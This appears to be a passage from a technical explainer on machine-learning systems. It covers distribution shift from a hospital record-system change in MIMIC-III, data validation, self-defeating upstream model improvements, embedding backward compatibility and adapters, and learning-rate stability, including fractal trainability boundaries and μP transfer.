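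The hospital case comes from *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The same hospital supplied records for the simulations by Vaid and colleagues. To protect privacy, the public version of MIMIC-III moves each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, so researchers usually tested their models on a random set of patients. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

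In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision. The database identifies each kind of measurement by a numeric code, and MetaVision used different codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. A model with one feature per code then receives nothing under 211, and if it was trained only on data from the old system, it has never learned to use 220045.

The study covered 21,877 intensive-care stays of at least 36 hours. The models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days. In the data, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care and 47.1% of stays lasted more than three days. The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, plus seven features for gender and race. The researchers compared logistic regression, random forests and two kinds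 of neural network for data that arrive over time, LSTM and GRU-D.

The models kept running after the switch because missing values were normal. Even under one system, patients get only a few of the possible tests, and more than 90% of the hourly values in the data were blank. The researchers' software filled each gap with the patient's last measurement. It also recorded whether staff had measured the value in that hour and how long it had been since the last measurement. This helps when a nurse has skipped a reading, but the software cannot distinguish a skipped reading from one stored under a new code. If a program fills in the average heart rate when it has no earlier reading, the model would receive a normal-looking value for a patient whose heart is racing at 150 beats per minute, and no error message would appear.

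The table shows the results for predicting death. The researchers tested each model on every year from 2003 to 2012, after training it on all the earlier years. "Largest fall" is the difference in AUROC between 2003 and the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
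| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original codes, accuracy fell sharply after the 2008 switch. The losses were smaller for length of stay, where the random forest's largest fall was 0.10 and GRU-D's was 0.01. But the models were not very good at that task to begin with, averaging an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.67 over the years.

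Most models recovered slowly even when they were retrained every year, and GRU-D began to improve only after about two years of data from the new system. One likely reason is that most of the training data still came from the old system. If the switch came in the middle of 2008 and every year had the same number of patients, only about a sixth of the training examples from 2001 to 2009 would have used the new codes.

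The usual random test would have hidden much of this. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 when the researchers shuffled the years and an average of 0.76 when they tested it on future years. Shuffling puts patients from both systems into the training set, so the model learns both sets of codes, which a model in use before 2008 could not have done.

### Grouping codes by what they measure

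Nestor and colleagues addressed this by combining codes that measure the same thing. They used clinical knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them. The white blood cell count, for example, combines three codes from the old system and one from the new. Values keep arriving in the same feature when the hospital changes systems. Grouping also reduced the share of missing values to 78%.

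As the table shows, this reduced the random forest's largest fall from 0.29 to 0.06. Better resistance to the switch explains only part of the rise in the averages. Even when the years were shuffled, grouping raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.85, probably in part because it gave the model fewer, fuller columns to learn from. For length of stay, the random forest's average rose only from 0.67 to 0.68.

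Automatic methods did less well. One matched the codes' written descriptions to a standard medical vocabulary, which helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover. Another, principal component analysis, which compresses many features into a few weighted combinations, did worse than leaving the codes alone. This is unsurprising because the combinations still depend on the old codes.

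Grouping by hand has drawbacks. The list applies only to this database, so another hospital would need its own experts to write one. Grouping also discards distinctions, such as whether a glucose reading came from a finger prick or a laboratory. The study was retrospective, so no patient received care based on these models. A hospital knows when it is replacing its record system and can match the codes before the switch. The falls in AUROC estimate what happens if nobody does this for a particular model, which is most likely when the people who run the record system don't know that the model exists.

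### Checks on incoming data

Data validation means testing each new batch of data against written expectations, called a schema, before a model uses it. The schema can list the features, their types, the range of allowed values and the share that may be missing. Programs can also check properties of the whole batch, such as the number of rows. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation is a widely known tool that Breck and colleagues introduced in 2019, according to *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024). It drafts a schema from earlier data for a person to approve, then compares later batches with it. The survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that when a batch breaks the schema, a person has to decide whether to repair the data or update the schema.

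These checks can catch faults that testing the model can miss. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) points out that a fault in the incoming data probably affects the held-out data too, so a retrained model can pass its test and still do badly in use.

Applying the common checks to the two cases gives the following results.

| Check | Would it catch Cloudflare's file? | Would it catch the hospital's new codes? |
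|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | Yes, over 200 instead of about 60 | No, there are as many patients as before |
| No repeated feature names | Yes | No, old and new codes differ |
| All expected features present | No, all 60 are there | Yes, code 211 has disappeared |
| No unknown features | No, the duplicates have familiar names | Yes, code 220045 is new |
| Correct data types | No | No, heart rates are still numbers |
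| Values within range | No, the file has no measurements | No, filled-in values look normal |
| Share of missing values | No | Yes, heart rate is suddenly always blank |

No single check in the table catches both failures. After Cloudflare's outage, a team might start counting rows and looking for duplicates, but those checks would miss the hospital's switch. *BPMN4sML* (2022), a notation for describing machine-learning workflows, includes disappearing features among the faults that a validation step should look for.

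The checks also have to run before the hospital's software filters the data or fills in missing values. If the software extracts only the codes that a model already uses, code 220045 never reaches the check for unknown features. If it has already filled the gaps, the check on missing values finds nothing wrong.

It takes longer to detect that a rare measurement has disappeared. Staff record heart rate so often that its disappearance would be obvious within a day. But suppose that only 5% of patients get a certain blood test and ten patients arrive each day. The chance that none of them gets the test is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a daily alarm for its absence would go off on most days. Over a month with 300 patients, the chance is practically zero, and an alarm would almost certainly mean a real change. However, the model might run for weeks without that input before the alarm went off.

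Martin Greenfield, who runs the monitoring company Quod Orbis, said in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that Cloudflare lacked automated checks on configurations before they went live. He has a commercial interest in such checks, but the criticism is fair. Counting 60 rows takes almost no time, so a check before distribution would not have slowed the response to attackers, whereas a staged release might have.

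A check is only useful if the response to a failed check is safe. The limit of 200 was already a crude check on the number of rows, and it correctly rejected the bad file, but the rejection crashed the program. The limit was also too loose to catch a file that listed each of the 60 features twice. If the software had then matched the rows to the wrong inputs, it might have produced false scores without crashing. For Cloudflare, the best response is to keep the previous file, because an hour-old list of features is nearly as good as a new one. The hospital cannot safely reuse old data in this way, because an hour-old heart rate can be dangerously misleading and a newly admitted patient has no earlier reading. It would have to suspend the model's scores, or use a simpler method, until somebody had matched the codes.

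Strict checks also produce false alarms. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that existing tools raised many of them on companies' text data and often needed a person to intervene. It proposes inferring the usual pattern of machine-generated text, such as the format of a date or a product number, from a large collection of other tables. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a method that instead derives checks from a data pipeline's own past batches. In tests on 2,000 pipelines in commercial use, the method did better than existing products, and it could work with as little as seven days of history. Cloudflare's program produced about 2,000 feature files in a week, all the same size, so even a simple rule based on past files would have flagged the first bad one. The hospital's old codes had seven years of history, and a similar rule could have flagged their disappearance, but it could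 not have identified which new code replaced each one.

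## Improving one model and making the whole system worse

Retraining the furnace model fixed the harm from correcting the half-scale sensor, but retraining is not always enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that improving an upstream model can make a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new outputs. They call this a self-defeating improvement. Checks on incoming data would not prevent it, because the new data are more accurate than the old and the engineers already know about the change.

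### Where the error in a two-model system comes from

Let v be an upstream model and w a downstream model that uses v's output, so that the system turns an input x into w(v(x)). In a self-driving car, v might estimate distances from camera images, and w might use those distances to find pedestrians. Each model has its own measure of error and its own fixed test set. Engineers replace v with v′, which has a lower error at v's task, and retrain w on the new outputs to get w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

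R(w′, v′) > R(w, v),

where R(w, v) is the average error at the downstream task when w works on the outputs of v.

To find the source of the extra error, Wu and colleagues compare w with three ideals. R* is the lowest error that any system could achieve at the downstream task. The model w† is the best possible rule for using v's outputs. The model w_H is the best such rule among those that w's training can choose from, which might include only straight-line boundaries. Then

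R(w, v) − R* = [R(w†, v) − R*] + [R(w_H, v) − R(w†, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(w_H, v)].

From left to right, the brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. Since R* stays the same whatever the engineers do, a self-defeating improvement must increase at least one bracket.

Upstream error arises when v's output lacks information that w needs. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network to separate the digits 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9 from the other five in images of house numbers. They then trained a simple model to tell 1s from 7s using the network's internal features. As they gave the network more training data, it got better at its own task and the simple model got worse. The network improves by treating 1s and 7s alike, which removes the information needed to tell them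 apart.

Approximation error arises when w is too simple to use v's output. Suppose a furnace is safe between 900 and 1,100 degrees, and a faulty sensor shows 0 whenever the temperature passes 1,100. An alarm that fires when the reading is below 900 then catches both a cold furnace and an overheated one. After a technician repairs the sensor, it shows an overheated furnace's true temperature, such as 1,200, and no single threshold can catch both problems. Retraining the alarm can only change which problem it misses. An alarm with two thresholds would catch both.

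Estimation error comes from limited training data. A better v can make the best downstream rule more complicated, so w needs more examples to learn it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must learn a curved boundary from six labelled points. Collecting more labels would reduce this error, but would not help with the furnace alarm.

### Mistakes that cancel out

The easiest example to check by hand has two upstream models. Each image shows a 1, a 6 or a 7. Model u predicts whether the image shows a 7, and model v predicts whether it shows a 1. The downstream model w receives only these two predictions and uses them to predict whether the image shows a 6.

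Suppose there are 100 images of each digit, and both upstream models mistake 30 of the 1s for 7s and 30 of the 7s for 1s. Engineers then replace u with a version that makes no mistakes.

| Images | Number | Old u: a 7? | New u: a 7? | v: a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1s | 70 | No | No | Yes |
| Misread 1s | 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Clear 7s | 70 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misread 7s | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
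| 6s | 100 | No | No | No |

With the old u, every 1 and every 7 gets exactly one "yes" and every 6 gets none. The downstream model makes no errors, although u and v are each wrong on 20% of the images. With the new u, the 30 misread 1s get two "no" answers, just like the 6s. Any downstream model must give these 130 images the same label, and the best choice is 6. The downstream error rises from 0 to 10%, and retraining cannot reduce it. Improving v as well would bring it back to 0.

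Wu and colleagues call this part of the upstream error "upstream compatibility error", because the best version of v depends on which u it works with. They reproduced the pattern with trained networks by swapping the labels of up to half of the 1s and 7s, starting with the hardest images. The downstream error was lowest when both upstream models were good, fairly low when both were poor, and higher when only one had improved. These matched mistakes are contrived, but two models that learn from the same faulty labels could easily share some.

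Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, because all three would pass. The new u is right about every image instead of 80% of them, v performs as before, and w makes no errors when both of its inputs are correct. The failure depends on whether u and v make their mistakes on the same images, which their separate error rates don't measure. To detect it, engineers would have to test w on the actual outputs of the new u and the existing v.

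### Better distances, fewer pedestrians found

Wu and colleagues also tested a more realistic system, of the kind a self-driving car might use. A depth model takes images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A fixed program turns these distances into a three-dimensional cloud of points. One detector then looks for cars in the cloud, and another looks for pedestrians within 20 metres.

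The change was to a learning setting, the loss that the depth model minimises. The old model minimised the error in disparity, which is the shift in an object's position between the two images. Disparity is inversely proportional to distance, so a one-metre mistake for an object 10 metres away counts about 23 times as much as the same mistake at 50 metres. The new model minimised the error in metres, which counts both mistakes equally. By that measure the new model was better, with an average error of 0.807 metres instead of 0.820.

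The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false detections. The researchers tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | True distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 38.75 | 39.91 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 32.78 | 33.64 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.20 | 30.53 | 59.08 |
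| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 46.15 | 44.10 | 60.99 |

Car detection improved by about a point, while pedestrian detection fell by two to four points. Each detector was trained with the same depth model it was tested with, so an outdated detector did not cause the decline. Wu and colleagues do not report how the old detectors performed on the new distances before retraining.

The likely cause is that the new depth model is better at long range but worse at short range. Its average error fell from 4.57 to 4.21 metres for objects more than 40 metres away, but rose from 0.24 to 0.27 metres for those within 10 metres. Most cars in the data were relatively far away, while all the pedestrians that counted were near.

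A detector can get worse even when its depth model improves on a measure that gives more weight to nearby objects. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used disparity as that measure, so the model trained on disparity became the improved one. They also trained the detectors on pedestrians at every distance but scored only those within 20 metres. Point-RCNN's score fell again, from 34.42 to 27.64, and Frustum PointNet's hardly changed. The researchers suspect that Point-RCNN learned the shape of a pedestrian partly from distant examples, whose points were now noisier. The better depth model for a detector may therefore depend on how engineers trained the detector as well as on what they use it for.

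The published scores have no margins of error, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The column for true distances also shows that accurate depth helps a great deal overall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that upstream improvements often benefit downstream models, but they show that this benefit can't be assumed without testing.

### Language models that read search results

Many chatbots use a similar chain, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search model finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) studied the irrelevant passages that such a search returns. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a passage with his eldest son's birth date is irrelevant but could mislead the model. The researchers told language models to decline to answer if a passage did not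 contain the answer, and measured the probability that they answered anyway.

Stronger search models returned irrelevant passages that were more distracting to the language model. Adding a reranker, a model that reorders the search results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A good search returns an irrelevant passage only if it looks relevant, and such a passage is more likely to mislead the language model. Better search also finds more of the right passages, so it does not necessarily make answers worse on balance. Fine-tuning the language model on especially distracting passages raised its accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary search results, so adapting the language model can recover some of the benefit of better search.

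A small language model may gain little even from a perfect search. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) separates the questions that a model with 7 billion weights could already answer (18.5%) from those it could not. Ordinary search results raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the unknown questions but reduced it by 51.2 points on the known ones. The net effect was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points.

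When the search always supplied the right passage, the net gain was only 4.2 points. As with the furnace alarm with one threshold, much of the upstream improvement is wasted because the downstream model cannot use it.

Cases where improving one model makes the whole system worse may be exceptions. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) reports that in many pipelines of language models, the overall result improves as each component improves, and uses this to choose a model for each step. A team can check whether its own pipeline behaves this way by swapping one component in the running system. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which describes twelve months of operation at a large company, recommends such tests, for example trying a new search model while keeping the language model the same.

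### Pinterest's Related Pins

Related Pins recommends images, which Pinterest calls pins, similar to the one a user is viewing. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes three years of the system's development. By the end of that period, the system accounted for more than 40% of the pins users saved. Programs called candidate generators first narrow billions of pins to about 1,000. A ranking model then orders these by how likely the user is to save them.

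Adding or changing a candidate generator could make the ranking model worse. The model had learned from the old generators' candidates and then had to rank a different mix, which is a distribution shift. If a test of a new generator went badly, engineers could not tell whether its candidates were poor or the ranking model had not trained on any like them. So they began adding the new candidates to the training data for some time before training a new ranking model and running the test.

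Correcting upstream data caused the same problem as repairing the half-scale sensor. For instance, if another team fixed a bug in how it calculated a pin's category, the ranking model's results could get worse. Engineers had to retrain the model by hand on the corrected data and release the data and model together. This was slow, and they could do it only if someone told them about the correction. They considered continual automatic retraining a better solution.

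A component called Memboost depended on the ranking model in a subtler way. It added a bonus to the scores of pins that users had often clicked or saved before, and engineers set the size of the bonus by hand through live experiments. Suppose the ranking model gives two pins scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the second pin gets a bonus of 0.8. The second pin then ranks first, with 2.3. If a new ranking model puts the pins in the same order but doubles every score, the totals are 4.0 and 3.8, and the first pin ranks first instead. Pinterest removed this dependency by giving the ranking model the records of past clicks and saves as features, so that each retraining sets their weight again.

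The ranking model's hyperparameters also became unsuitable when other parts of the system changed. Pinterest built a tool that searches for good hyperparameters automatically, so engineers could retune them every time they changed the model.

Memboost could also hide a mistake, because it puts popular pins back into the results if earlier stages have dropped them. A live test of a worse ranking model might therefore show no harm. The ranking model also affected its own training data by determining which pins users saw, much as the treatment prompted by hospital models affects the data they are trained on. A new model trained on recent data could not outperform the existing one. Pinterest solved this by showing unranked, randomly chosen candidates for a small share of requests, which is far easier for a website than withholding warnings is for a hospital.

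Liu and colleagues do not report how much harm any of these changes did. In their examples, unlike Wu and colleagues', retraining on the right data generally solved the problem. These examples are good evidence that components depend on each other in practice, but they do not show how common self-defeating improvements are.

### Training the models together

Liu and colleagues' general solution was to train as much of the system as possible jointly, or at least to automate it. Full joint training adjusts every model's weights to reduce the error at the end of the chain, so an upstream change that worsens the final result counts as an error during training.

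Training a system's models together can take too long to be practical. In *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a LinkedIn system that combines a language model, which reads profiles and job adverts, with a network that learns from connections between people and jobs. When they trained the two together, training time rose from 48 hours to about 550, even with a small language model, and the results were significantly worse, so they trained the models separately.

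Joint training is also often impossible. The usual method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error. That calculation cannot pass through a decision tree, because the tree's output changes in jumps, or through the text that one language model typically passes to the next. If the upstream model belongs to a cloud provider, its customers cannot change the weights. Wu and colleagues add that jointly training a model with thousands of downstream users would require some way to weigh their interests, which may conflict, as they do for cars and pedestrians.

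Researchers have developed methods that partly address this problem in pipelines of language models. *Optimas* (2025) learns a separate reward for each component that estimates how much its output contributes to the whole system's result. Engineers can then improve one component at a time without running the entire pipeline at every step, but how well this works depends on the accuracy of the estimates. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) extends a common method of training a single language model on people's preferences to the whole system.

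### Releasing models together or keeping the old version

If joint training is too expensive, a team can train the models one after another and release them as a set, as Pinterest did with its corrected data. This is harder with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, images or people and that a program compares to find related items. A recommendation system typically uses a model to produce embeddings of users or queries, then compares them with an index of item embeddings. Two versions of a model can represent the same thing with quite different numbers, so comparing a new query embedding with old item embeddings may give poor matches.

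Pinterest's advertising system faced this problem more than a decade after Related Pins launched in 2013. Building and deploying a large index can take days, so a query from one version of a model is matched against items from several earlier versions, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of the company's own post. Sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy* reports that new models had reduced errors by 20–45% in tests on logged data, but live results were unchanged or slightly worse for important groups of adverts. The logged tests used a single version, so they could not show the effect of mixing versions.

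Meta (2026) dealt with the same mismatch by rebuilding its retrieval system as a single model that contains the user model, item index, filters and scoring. Engineers publish these parts together and train some of them jointly. Meta reports that the system is much faster and gives better recommendations, but it does not say how much of the improvement came from keeping versions consistent. The approach requires one organisation to control every part and rebuild them all in the same software.

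Keeping a frozen copy of the old model gives downstream teams time to adapt, but the company then has to run two models at once. LinkedIn usually has to retire old embeddings when it introduces new ones, because it lacks the capacity to run both. Every downstream team must then retrain its models, and Liu, Shen and colleagues write that a migration often takes months or even quarters. A company that buys access to another company's model can keep using an old version only as long as the provider offers it.

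### Making a new model compatible with the old one

Developers can instead train the new model to produce outputs that existing systems can still use. In compatibility-preserving training, they add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new model's task + λ × mismatch with the old model's outputs.

The hyperparameter λ controls how closely the new model matches the old one. At 0 it has no effect, and at a very high value the new model copies the old one, including its mistakes.

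The effect of a penalty also depends on which differences between the old and new models it counts. One option is to penalize only new mistakes, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. This is a sensible safeguard, since *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* points out that an update to a cloud image-recognition service can introduce errors that disrupt customers' software even if the service improves on average. But it would not have helped in the digit example, where the improved u made no new mistakes. Only a penalty on every difference would have protected w, by discouraging the improvement to u.

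For embeddings, the penalty lets new queries search an index that the old model built. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) explains that developers have to apply the penalty during training, so adding it to a finished model means training that model again. The paper instead proposes an adapter, a small extra model that translates new embeddings into the old format without changing the large model.

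LinkedIn uses a very simple adapter, a table of weights W chosen so that

W × new embedding ≈ old embedding.

Downstream models can keep running on the translated values until their owners retrain them. Liu, Shen and colleagues found no loss of performance in live tests. However, the translation is meant to match the old results, so a downstream team still has to retrain to benefit from the new model.

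Adapters did much worse in a broader test in *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tried five types on 15 pairs of old and new embedding models. Earlier work had reported that adapters reached 95–99% of the new model's recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten search results. Zhao and colleagues argue that adapters should instead be compared with the old model, because a company could keep using it. In one typical upgrade, recall was 0.834 with the old model and 0.881 with the new one. An adapter therefore had to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model, and the best one reached 64%.

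On 14 of the 15 pairs, every adapter did worse than the old model. On the remaining pair, an upgrade between two sizes of the same language-model family, the best adapter gained 0.004, about a tenth of the full improvement. Similarity between models may also explain LinkedIn's better result, since successive versions of one company's system probably have more in common than models from different developers. LinkedIn's adapter also feeds downstream models that use many other features, so small translation errors may matter less than they do in a direct search.

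The system can also translate in the other direction, from old embeddings to new ones. New queries can then search a single index while embeddings computed by the new model replace the translated ones one by one. But *PoTAS* (2026) notes that the system has to translate the whole collection before it can use the new model for any query.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a gradual migration. The old index picks 50 candidates for each query, and the new model encodes any it has not yet processed, then reorders all 50. In the same typical upgrade, this method came within 0.002 of the new model's recall after encoding about a quarter of the documents. Encoding 50 documents added between 31 and 187 milliseconds to a search on the researchers' hardware. The method also only postpones the work, since a company must still encode every document with the new model before it can retire the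 old index.

When the upstream model belongs to another company, customers cannot add a compatibility penalty to its training. They can still fit an adapter, which requires only outputs from the old and new versions for the same inputs. But they cannot do this if the provider withdraws the old version before they have saved any of its outputs.

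## Small changes in learning rate and training length

Pinterest's engineers had to retune their ranking model's hyperparameters when they changed other parts of the system. Similar changes can make a learning rate unsuitable. Even a model with a single weight shows why.

### When a learning rate stops working

Let w be the distance between the weight and its best value, and let the loss be ½λw². The constant λ is the curvature, which is higher when the loss rises more steeply on either side of its minimum. Gradient descent, the basic training method, multiplies the slope of the loss by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weight. The slope here is λw, so each step turns w into

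w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

Training converges only if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so ηλ must lie between 0 and 2. With η = 0.3 and λ = 4, the factor is −0.2, and a weight's offset from the minimum goes from 1 to −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008.

Suppose that an upstream team doubles the scale of the feature, as the technician did when correcting the half-scale furnace sensor. If the model multiplies the feature by its weight and minimises half the squared error, λ is the average square of the feature, so it rises from 4 to 16. The factor becomes −3.8, and the weight overshoots further at every step. Its offset from its best value goes from 1 to −3.8, 14.4 and −54.9, and exceeds 600,000 after ten steps. Retraining fixed the problem with the corrected sensor, but here it would fail with the old learning rate, even though the new data are just as informative. A rate of 0.075 would restore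 the factor of −0.2. Many teams avoid the problem by rescaling each feature to a standard range before training, which works if they recalculate the scaling after the change.

A very low learning rate would be safe but slow. In a model with many weights, the curvature differs by direction, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, training diverges at any rate above 0.1. Convergence is fastest overall at about 0.095, only 5% below that limit.

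Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem at YouTube in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*. Their ranking model trains continually on new data and needs a high learning rate to keep up. They found that adding a feature or a prediction task could make training diverge, and they suspect that sudden shifts in the data also make the loss steeper. One model was training normally at step 198,700 but was no better than guessing 200 steps later.

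Temporary fixes, such as raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, worked until the model became more complex. The researchers then developed Clippy, which shrinks any update that would change a weight by more than about half its size. Three test models diverged at the usual learning rate without such protection, but all three trained successfully at twice that rate with Clippy.

### A fractal boundary

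In the one-weight model, the boundary between success and failure is exactly ηλ = 2. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps the boundary for small neural networks and finds that it is more complicated. The basic network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights, with a separate learning rate for each of its two layers, and it trained on random data. Each image of the boundary covered a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 pairs of learning rates, and every point was a complete training run, usually of 500 steps. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same data, so only the learning rates differed.

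Sohl-Dickstein doubled the magnification of the boundary about 50 times, and new detail kept appearing at scales spanning more than ten powers of ten. A shape with detail at every scale is a fractal, and its dimension measures how intricate it is. To estimate the dimension, a program counts how many boxes of a given size it takes to cover the boundary. Halving the size of the boxes multiplies the count by 2^D, where D is the dimension. A smooth curve has D = 1, and a shape that fills the plane has D = 2.

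The boundary's dimension, D, indicates how well one run predicts another. If two runs have settings a distance ε apart, their outcomes can differ only if the boundary passes between them. So the uncertain area is the area within ε of the boundary, which is roughly proportional to ε^(2 − D). The last column of the table uses this formula to show how much the uncertain area shrinks when ε becomes ten times smaller. Sohl-Dickstein measured the dimensions in the table. Tanh and ReLU are functions that networks commonly apply to the output of each hidden unit.

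| Experiment | Fractal dimension | Uncertain area shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary, for comparison | 1 | 10 |
| Linear network | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| ReLU network | 1.20 | 6.3 |
| tanh network, one training example | 1.41 | 3.9 |
| tanh network, small batches of data | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| tanh network, all data at every step | 1.66 | 2.2 |
| tanh network, varying the starting weights and one learning rate | 1.98 | 1.05 |

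A search that is ten times finer removes 90% of the uncertain area when the boundary is smooth, but about 5% in the last experiment. Near the real boundary, any smooth formula for the highest safe learning rate would have both outcomes on both sides of its curve, however carefully it was fitted.

Even simple loss functions can produce a fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to such functions, and the boundary becomes fractal once the ripple is strong enough that the loss no longer curves upwards everywhere. But Sohl-Dickstein chose his regions by hand, and he points out that the boundary is smooth where the first layer's learning rate is so low that only the second layer trains.

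Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment with a small language model of 95,973 weights that learned to predict characters in Shakespeare, and measured dimensions from 1.54 to 1.98. These results are good evidence of sensitivity but weaker evidence of a fractal. Among other conditions, a run counted as successful only if its final loss was below a fixed cut-off. If final losses near the cut-off varied irregularly from one setting to the next, the map would be speckled, and random speckle also has a dimension close to 2.

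### How close real settings are to the boundary

In a blog post about the experiment, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) writes that the best learning rate in a search is typically the largest one that still converges. Developers of large models appear to choose rates further below the convergence boundary. The developers of the 10-billion-weight language model in *KORMo* (2025) chose a rate of 0.0007 after finding that 0.003 caused oscillations and instability, so the boundary was at most about four times their setting. At that distance, boundary detail on a scale of one part in a million makes no practical difference, and mapping it would take millions of full training runs.

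Well inside the boundary, the effect of hyperparameters is much more regular. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings on each of three tasks. Across a third to a half of the range they searched, the loss formed a simple bowl around the best settings, plus some random noise. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a similar bowl to the loss of language models. In their fit, the extra loss grows with the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen learning rate and the best one. Doubling the best rate therefore adds as much loss as halving it, and quadrupling it adds four times as much as doubling it. When the loss has this shape, a developer can find the best settings with a few trial runs.

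A larger practical risk is that the learning rate at which training fails can change with model size. In *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025), a learning rate of 0.0015 worked for a model with 1 billion weights, but training collapsed at that rate for a model with 8 billion. The researchers lowered the rate to 0.0003 for the larger model.

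Developers also cannot reliably calculate the highest stable learning rate from the curvature of the loss. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, with language models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each point they replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated training at various learning rates. In one typical case, the simulation was stable at the rate in use but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, while the real training was much harder to destabilise.

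The difference arises because a real network's curvature changes during training. In earlier experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the curvature often rose close to 2/η and stayed there while the loss kept falling. A higher learning rate therefore tends to keep training in flatter regions, up to a point. When Cai and colleagues raised the peak rate to 0.04, the simulated limit averaged only a tenth of the rate in use, and the model finished with a higher loss. The condition ηλ < 2 explains why training can diverge, but it doesn't give a dependable safety margin for a real network.

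### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

Searching for the best learning rate on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers often search on a small model and convert the result for the large one. A widely used conversion rule, the maximal update parametrization (μP), accounts for differences in width, the number of units in each layer.

A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel out, but training updates tend to push the unit's output in the same direction. With Adam, the usual training method for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, per step. In a layer with n inputs, the output can therefore change by an amount proportional to ηn, so doubling the width doubles the effect of a step. μP compensates by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor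 by which the width grows. If 0.008 is best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. μP also reduces the size of the starting weights, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best base learning rate for linear networks approaches a constant as width grows under μP, but not under the standard set-up. μP has also worked on other networks. In *Summer-22B* (2026), the developers of a video model carried settings from 30 million weights to 1 billion, and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000, with little adjustment. But in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which applies μP to networks for particle physics, training became unstable when the researchers transferred the learning rate to large networks.

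The largest direct comparison also went against μP. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula to their best learning rates:

best rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (pieces of words). On two broad tests of knowledge, the models that used the formula did better than those that used μP. The original version of μP covers only width, and the researchers had to extend it to longer training and, for the larger model, greater depth. The weakness may therefore lie in the extensions.

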